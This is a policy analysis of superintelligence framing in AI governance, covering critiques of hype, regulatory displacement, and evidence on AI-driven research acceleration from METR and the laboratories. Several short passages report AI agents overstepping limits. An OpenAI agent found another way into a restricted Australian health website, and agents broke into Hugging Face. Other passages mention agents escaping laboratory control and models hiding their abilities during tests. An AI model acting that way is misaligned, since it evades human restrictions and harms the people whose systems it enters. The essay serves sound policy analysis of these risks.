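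If this is right, governments will see the effects sector by sector, with time for ordinary regulators to respond. They will also have much less reason to race. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list one essay arguing that AGI is not a milestone, because no capability threshold leads to sudden impacts, and another arguing that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. The second argument applies to the case for a long ban, because the length of a worthwhile delay depends heavily on the assumed risk, which no government can measure.

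The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 policy essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI has affected jobs slowly. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages rose even in jobs that looked easy to automate. But Thompson thinks AI's cyber and biological risks justify "extraordinary" measures, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

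Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse. A criminal with a better hacking tool can use it the same day, while a hospital may need months to fix its systems. Their argument about misuse instead depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on what governments do to help defenders.

They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They think the voluntary tests that Washington was then considering, which score low on this scale, could give defenders useful time. The Sanders-Casar bill would score high on restricting people before harm occurs, but low on bypassing lawmaking, because Congress would have to pass it. The responsibility criterion fits misuse much better than loss of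 control, because a laboratory whose own agent escapes and breaks into a hospital's computer systems would bear direct responsibility for the harm.

They worry mainly that nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep dangerous abilities out of most people's hands, would fail and that governments would respond by expanding it. Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they argue, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep enforcing nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then license each release, and perhaps control where researchers can work. They cite the US government's earlier restrictions on encryption software, which led to a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of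 online banking.

Critics of the superintelligence framing would rather governments put their effort into resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Software companies learned to test code automatically, distribute repairs faster and pay people who report flaws. For years, automated tools have found flaws at a scale no person could match, and defenders have used them too because anyone could download them. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. The critics admit that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds knocking out leading websites, and that Washington is bad at this kind of work. Resilience needs many agencies to act together and Congress to pay for it, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

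A critic on the forum LessWrong objects in *AI is not normal technology* that gradual effects would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Yet the critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right because AI is not normal, which makes it too dangerous for the West to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

The thesis is weakest on recursive self-improvement, the case that worries Britain's AI Security Institute. It would not have to wait for hospitals and insurers to reorganise, because it needs only a few laboratories to adopt AI for their own research, which they are doing quickly. The May essay also predates the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents carried out an attack that did not depend on anyone adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the worry about automated research in an August essay, which argues from two case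 studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, though a better model could overturn that conclusion.

### Who gains from the talk

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who say that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. A minister who believes both claims will ask AI companies how they should be regulated. An ITWeb columnist adds in *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* that once people think AI is unstoppable, adopting it becomes a race, and anyone who asks about evidence or cost seems to be resisting progress. On this view, companies can capture regulation by influencing which risks get attention and whose expertise counts, even if they don't write every rule.

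Salvaggio (2026) wrote *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* a day before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Shortly before, METR, an independent evaluator with close ties to the industry, had published a report commissioned by Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying competitors might copy its techniques. That may be a good commercial reason, and the estimate may be accurate, but investors and ministers have to make decisions that depend on it without being able to check it.

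The idea is much older than the companies. As Salvaggio notes, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) treats the idea's age as a reason for suspicion and calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical problems. Newport thinks that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He still thinks the attempt can do harm, so his doubts don't oblige him to support leaving the companies alone.

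The ITWeb columnist's comparison of AI companies to tobacco and fossil fuel firms is awkward because those firms played down the dangers of their products, while Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned about them. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he wrote "Superintelligence is arriving," warned that people could lose control of it, and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Members of Congress responded by demanding a ban. A company that only wanted to sell chatbots would have chosen a safer message. However, calling a product powerful enough to be dangerous also implies that it is valuable, so investors may reward the company for the same warning that led legislators to demand a ban.

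Governments can therefore learn little about the danger from the companies' motives. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the executives who want to slow down may be acting out of self-interest, but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Because the companies have a stake in the matter, governments have good reason to get evidence from someone else, but at present they often can't. Even AISI's directors, who have nothing to sell, told Burnham that many of their figures came from the developers.

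### Harms that have already happened

The complaint that the framing diverts attention concerns people whom ordinary software has already hurt. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because a risk-scoring program treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after face-recognition software matched an old driving-licence photo to shop footage. Both programs did damage because officials trusted them, and neither was close to general intelligence.

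ITWeb columnist Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the policy conversation in September 2026, as they have at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. Sinha argues that fear of rogue minds and utopian hype rely on the same broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern and derail policy. Sinha would rather ask who approves a system's use, who checks its output and who answers for its mistakes.

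Some of these critics want stricter rules for frontier companies. Hansen lists harms including environmental damage from data centres, the taking of personal and professional data, and the exploitation of low-paid workers in poorer countries who filter toxic material. He complains that British oversight is split among agencies that look at AI only after a business or public service has started using it and leave the American designers alone. He calls for the binding regulation that Labour dropped, which is close to what people worried about superintelligence want.

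### Governments that keep applications first

This approach got its largest platform when India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley, and successive hosts had changed the key word in its name from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, said the government was measuring AI's effects on society, and named farming, weather forecasting and climate change as areas of benefit, according to Outlook Business' *We are measuring AI's positive and negative impact on society*. He also warned of potential harms that governments must address.

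In *India must lead in AI, says IT minister* (2025), Vaishnaw calls AI the biggest technological shift in recent decades, with an impact comparable to the internet's. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same comparison. Vaishnaw's test suits a country that mostly uses frontier models built elsewhere, because a farmer can judge the value of a better rain forecast within a growing season. The test is little help against an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California and breaks into an Indian bank, since measuring the benefits of farming software would not reveal that risk.

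Britain's position has shifted more. Narayan used to talk mainly about adoption, which he told Sifted was "the economic opportunity of our lifetime". On 1 October he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and said the government had to find a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

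Narayan told people who wanted a ban that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. It lacked the energy and data centres to build one, he said at the Labour Party conference, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. So he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who said Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Copyright law also would not stop a company that had licensed all its data, however dangerous its model.

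By 12 October Narayan was announcing the age of superintelligence. LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* reports that when Times Radio asked him about human extinction in early December, he replied, "I'm incredibly worried about it." His long-term remedy was still for Britain to build the technology itself, "shaped by our values". His tone had changed a great deal in two months, but his economic policy had hardly changed. This supports the critics' claim that superintelligence dominates what ministers talk about, but it is weak evidence that superintelligence determines what they do.

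### Has superintelligence displaced other rules?

The EU offers the best evidence of displacement. Most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A job applicant whom a recruitment program marks down in spring 2027 will therefore lack protections she would have had under the old timetable. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which let it investigate the makers of the most powerful ones, still took effect in August 2026.

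The reasons for the delay fit the critics' theory less well than its timing does. The EU had fixed the start date for its powers over general-purpose models two years earlier. It postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because companies and governments wanted lighter rules to help Europe compete. A belief that AI is a race may have encouraged the wish for lighter rules, and the Commission has used the language of AGI in its investment plans. But a government can want fewer burdens on business without thinking about superintelligence. The law that postponed the duties also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, from December 2026.

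Other governments added protections while talk of superintelligence was at its peak. In September 2026, the month Sinha describes, California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone entirely to AI. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill with a similar rule in October 2025, when fewer politicians were discussing superintelligence. Britain acted against AI-made intimate images created without consent. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for one bill covering the whole field, apparently seeing no need to choose between the two agendas.

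The critics also need to show that governments would have done more about existing harms if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. The years before 2023 are a rough test. Hardly any legislator was discussing superintelligence then, and Congress still passed no general law on privacy or hiring algorithms. Regulating existing harms had powerful opponents then and still does. The Trump administration's lawyers are challenging state AI laws because they consider the laws a burden on business.

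Survey evidence also counts against displacement, at least among the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias or misinformation. The finding does not settle what happens inside governments, because it is harder for a ministry to work on both problems than for a person to worry about both.

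Britain's clearest case of displacement came in February 2025, when ministers placed bias outside AISI's remit. But they did so to focus the institute on crime and national security at least as much as on superintelligence. No other body received the institute's staff and access to models to continue its work on bias.

### What voters acted on

In the November 2026 midterms, voters passed nearly three-quarters of the local measures on data centres. These votes are good evidence of which parts of AI people care about, because each decided a definite proposal with legal consequences. But they are unrepresentative, because residents tend to organise ballot measures where a project has already annoyed people.

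The NBC exit poll, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, covered far more people but reveals less about what they wanted. A pensioner angry about her power bill, a programmer afraid of extinction and an electrician who wanted a data centre built could all give the same answer. The poll also cannot show that AI changed anyone's vote, because people often choose a party first and find reasons afterwards. It does show that candidates can no longer treat AI as a specialist subject.

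The local votes weaken the claim that talk of superintelligence has drawn attention from everyday effects, because so many people voted about electricity bills and noise. The next rules on such effects may well come from the states. Democrats won six more governorships, giving them 30, and took full control of six more state governments, and many candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance, according to Lau and colleagues.

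### Shared tools and scarce people

The two agendas often need the same tools, as a break-in at an Australian government health website in June 2026 shows. An OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines, a harmless task. When the site restricted what it could see, it found another way in, as Narayan describes in LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. Officials said no personal medical records were known to have been accessed. The incident would concern people worried about superintelligence because an agent got round a human restriction, and people worried about public services because a health department could not protect its data from a company's product.

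Both would want somebody to test the agent before it could reach the open internet, the company to tell the Australian government quickly, and a court to be able to make the company pay for any damage. The same tests could check whether an agent that handles benefit claims refuses people with foreign names more often, and whether it opens files it has no permission to see. Narayanan and Kapoor say people on both sides support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, though Washington had taken no concrete action on these measures when they wrote.

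Incident reporting has perhaps the broadest support. The AI Act requires it both for high-risk uses and for the most powerful general-purpose models. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that companies may not have to report events like the Hugging Face attack or the Australian breach unless regulators interpret the rules in light of their purpose. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Britain is studying how to identify serious incidents and near misses. In the United States, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory reporting, liability rules, and a government power to halt the release of models that could cause a catastrophe.

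Resilience work can also protect against both present and future threats. Woollacott reports that two British pilot schemes used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. Those repairs protect benefit claimants from ordinary thieves as well as from an AI agent that has escaped its operators' control, and starting them did not require agreement on how near superintelligence is.

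Legislative time is harder to share. A parliament passes only so many bills a year, and a single bill covering everything from frontier laboratories to hiring software would give opponents more clauses to attack. If ministers split the bill, one half has to go first. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. Narayan is reluctant to legislate for its own sake, so neither half may be guaranteed a place. In Congress, committees are already arguing about which of them would handle AI.

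Experts are also scarce, but testing frontier models and auditing everyday software compete for only some of the same people. An engineer who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test could also examine a welfare department's fraud software, and laboratories pay such engineers far more than governments do. But auditing hiring software mostly takes statisticians and employment lawyers, who could not test a frontier model for hacking skills. A government could therefore fund both kinds of work without one taking all the other's staff. The likelier danger is that ministers fund the frontier team, which gets them invited to summits, and leave the labour inspectorate as it was.

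## The evidence that superintelligence is near, and its limits

Officials who think superintelligence is near usually reason from the same few facts. AI systems can do more every few months and already do much of the work of building their successors, so each generation may soon speed up work on the next until AI surpasses people. AISI's directors gave Burnham a cautious version of this argument, and Alexandr Wang of Meta published a much bolder one in November.

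Some of the evidence that superintelligence is near comes from measurement. Researchers track how fast AI improves, though mainly on tasks that a computer can mark. Laboratories count how much of their own research AI does, and in November an outside body reported on the pace at one of them. But nobody has observed a self-sustaining cycle, in which each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the last one did, or an AI that outperforms the best people in virtually every field. Anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 is extrapolating from what has happened so far and assuming that both will follow.

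### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known evidence of fast progress comes from METR, the non-profit evaluator that studied Anthropic in the autumn. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself might take five minutes or all night.

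METR measures the length of a task by timing people on it. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, it paid testers extra for speed or success, and counted them as failing if they gave up, got the answer wrong or were still working after eight hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful testers' times, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. Because this leaves out the people who failed, a task that most testers fail can look shorter than it is. METR then gives the same tasks to the models, with no time limit.

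For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and b at 1, a model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks. It would still complete one in five of the tasks that take a person 64 hours. These numbers are close to the real ones for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon is about four hours, according to Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

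METR has changed its tasks since 2025. The figure for GPT-2 below comes from the original set and the others from later work.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

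The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting year. In 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using new tasks introduced in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days using the old tasks. For models released since 2024, the estimate with the new tasks was 89 days. The shortest period gives the fastest rate but includes the fewest models.

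The choice of doubling rate greatly affects forecasts. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 160-hour one, roughly a working month, takes a little over three doublings. That is about 23 months at the seven-month rate, 14 months at the 131-day rate and less than 10 months at the 89-day rate.

### Where the yardstick runs out

METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. It had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours, according to a March 2026 staff note on sources of error. The note's author thought the selection of tasks mattered more than any choice in the analysis. People had been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In May, METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

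So "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound. Newer models have probably passed it, but the original chart can't show by how much. People who quote higher figures are using another measure to extend the trend. Naam reproduces Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for today's strongest models. Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, based it on Anthropic's internal index.

The scale is also uneven for shorter tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who wants an immediate halt to training frontier models, dropped that assumption when he reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes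 to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

GPT-4 was near the bottom of that flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, was beyond the top of it. The chart probably exaggerates how much AI improved between the two. It doesn't exaggerate the progress of later models in the same way, so Fithian's result does little to support the view that the recent gains are an illusion.

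METR published longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available models on work related to AI research. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

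One plausible reason for the gap is that much recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the ones that work. This requires a quick and reliable way to tell which answers work, and nobody has one for choosing a promising research direction, which may take a year to pay off. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the normal-technology argument, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. If models remain weak at choosing research directions, that will matter more for recursive self-improvement than for most other uses, because an AI that designs its successors has to decide what is worth trying.

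### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical methods resemble those exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers, so a new model can be scored without taking every test. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

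Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to METR's rate since 2023. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because both measures rely heavily on problems with answers that a computer can check, so they could miss the same weaknesses.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines one large jump in the index, when Claude Mythos Preview's score rose in two months by as much as the trend predicted for more than eight. Mythos may have been a larger model than its predecessors, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its own score relative to Epoch's.

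It is hard to show from public models alone that AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public releases could see one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the case for acceleration appears once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those.

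### What the laboratories report about themselves

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day as before. Anthropic called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. Tom's Hardware noted that the figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that the company had filed to go public days earlier. A more specific figure in the report comes from regularly asking Anthropic's models to make a piece of training code run faster. The result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

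Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises research output overall. Under standard economic assumptions, and assuming no decline in code quality, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher produces. He added that others at METR disagree and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. The estimate depends heavily on how much research relies on code. Eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research if output rises with the square root of the amount of code, but only 1.5 times if it rises with the fifth root.

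Anthropic's most quoted figure, from September, is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Todd extrapolated the trend and estimated that Claude would lead most of the company's research by the middle of 2027, and that the research would perhaps be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is like the work Claude has already taken over, but METR's results on judgement suggest that it is harder.

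In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the post behind the announcement, argued that the public needs to see how AI drives research inside laboratories. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time and called for a voluntary slowdown.

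The intern is less capable than its title suggests. In a November update, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, but succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. OpenAI concluded that people remain central to its research. Agents that fail at about two-thirds of the longer tasks would need close supervision, though they are improving quickly.

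### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November, governments had only the companies' word for such figures. Anthropic's safety reports had been more cautious than its publicity, but in May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that a survey of staff had too few respondents and vague questions. In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains.

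METR then sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training, computing, headcount and the scores of unreleased models. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the doubling of pace that Salvaggio criticised.

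METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast covers only "well-specified tasks" and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

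METR also listed reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers easily verified tasks, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. The estimate could be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

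METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration. The 80% share it gives to AI is a guess about the pace today, and in late 2025 other causes probably mattered a lot. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam mentions, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings can be true, because a laboratory can spend more on staff, data and experiments without changing how fast its training runs grow. Naam also thinks that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leaders.

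Some arithmetic helps to reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's August denial. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI therefore makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is short of the twofold speed-up Anthropic denied reaching. METR nevertheless thought that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

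Staff reported much larger gains than the index showed. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, people who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research had doubted a much smaller claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, because a true fourfold gain would be like having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. If staff were really 12 times as productive, the company would surely have more than doubled its pace, unless something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, held it back.

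METR saw no convincing sign that algorithms, computing or data would become a serious limit within 12 months. It was not confident in this view, having changed its mind several times as it learned more. It also understood that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, though METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Some findings did, and METR wrote that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but its access depends on the company's goodwill, a point that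 Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) makes on behalf of METR's critics. Anthropic gave outsiders access but withheld evidence from the public, while OpenAI has published more evidence but apparently without an outside check.

### Results from real work

Naam objects that benchmarks are much tidier than work. He used data OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published on tasks their own researchers gave to AI. He estimates that AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates derived from the Epoch index and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long.

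A large part of that gap comes from how METR counts time. Its testers are skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while a laboratory's researchers already know the code. Naam accepts that an expert might be as much as ten times faster. That would cut his 33-fold gap to about threefold, which a trend that doubles every four months would close in about half a year.

His argument about speed is more serious. He writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. A rough check is to fit METR's kind of curve to the four success rates OpenAI published for March and October, treating every task in a band as having the band's middle length. This puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly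 moved, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

Four numbers are weak evidence, and the 80% figures lie outside the range OpenAI measured. But the pattern is plausible. OpenAI's agents can now do some long tasks but are still unreliable at short ones, perhaps because unclear instructions and faulty tools cause failures in tasks of any length. Researchers may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. An official who hears that time horizons are doubling should ask at what success rate, because a 50% success rate can be useful to a laboratory testing research ideas but not to a tax office making assessments.

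### From faster research to an intelligence explosion

Even a reliable doubling of research speed would not by itself lead to superintelligence soon. If AI doubled the speed of research but never increased it further, ten years of progress would take five. An intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that people fear, requires each improvement to make the next one arrive sooner.

Suppose a laboratory takes four months to double some measure of its models' ability, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then take less than 20 months in total, so the ability would in theory become infinite within two years. In practice the laboratory would run out of some necessary resource first. Now suppose that at a second laboratory ideas get harder to find, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. After 20 months it would have managed fewer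 than four doublings. The two laboratories would look the same for the first four months, and for some time afterwards their results would be hard to tell apart with the noisy indices now available.

METR's evidence covers roughly one year at one company, and it can't yet show which laboratory Anthropic resembles. Published record results offer a little help. METR's August note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked them on seven well-known problems in making computation more efficient, including how fast people can train a small language model or an image classifier. AI contributed to the records on both training problems, but METR saw no clear acceleration on any of the seven. By contrast, finding software flaws and proving mathematical results had both sped up noticeably.

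This is probably the best public evidence against an intelligence explosion already being under way, since making training more efficient is a large part of AI research. But it is incomplete, because a laboratory with a much better way to train its models has good reason not to publish it. Anthropic's internal test of training code, which showed a 52-fold gain, is evidence for one.

The most eye-catching signs have come from mathematics. Wang's statement was a response to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, while working with Claude. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams reported it. METR's finding that mathematical discovery has sped up rests on a longer record and is better evidence than any single announcement.

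A confirmed proof would be a historic result, and it would show that AI can help with problems that have defeated the best mathematicians for more than a century. But people or a computer can check a proof line by line, and AI already does best at work that can be checked this way. Alpöge also describes the work as a collaboration. Wang's warning of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field" goes far beyond what the proof would show, and no test measures anything like that. He also predicted that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they could.

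### Forecasts, and what they forecast

METR's report made many forecasters bring their dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and led its *AI 2027* scenario, now thinks the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year.

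Mowshowitz is a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project, which thinks an AI able to fully automate AI research will more likely than not exist in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he gives this less than an even chance, but he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. By contrast, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," and considers the people who control the technology the real danger.

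These forecasts are less independent than they may appear. Mother Jones describes the forecasters as a small world, in which Cotra and Christiano are married to each other, and says that even there most people expect the worst risks in a few years, not a few months. Several of them revised their dates within weeks because of the same redacted report, so a minister who hears from five alarmed experts in one month may be hearing the same evidence each time. Some had previously underestimated progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

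The forecasters are also predicting different events. The AI Futures Project uses "superhuman AI researcher" for a system that can do the job of the best human AI researchers, and "top-expert-dominating AI" for one at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Mowshowitz counts even the first as superintelligence. Bostrom's definition would exclude it if it were very bad at negotiating treaties, and would also exclude an AI that only equalled the best experts in everything. The disaster Christiano warns about could come from a system weaker than superintelligence that many people had trusted with access to critical networks.

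"Recursive self-improvement" causes the same confusion. In his September essay, Amodei defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", a gradual process that has already begun. AISI reserves the term for a process without human intervention, which no laboratory has achieved. Two officials can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is here and both be right by their own definitions. By late November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) was listing a TechCrunch headline that Anthropic was "very close" to the capability. Readers of such a claim need to know which definition the company used.

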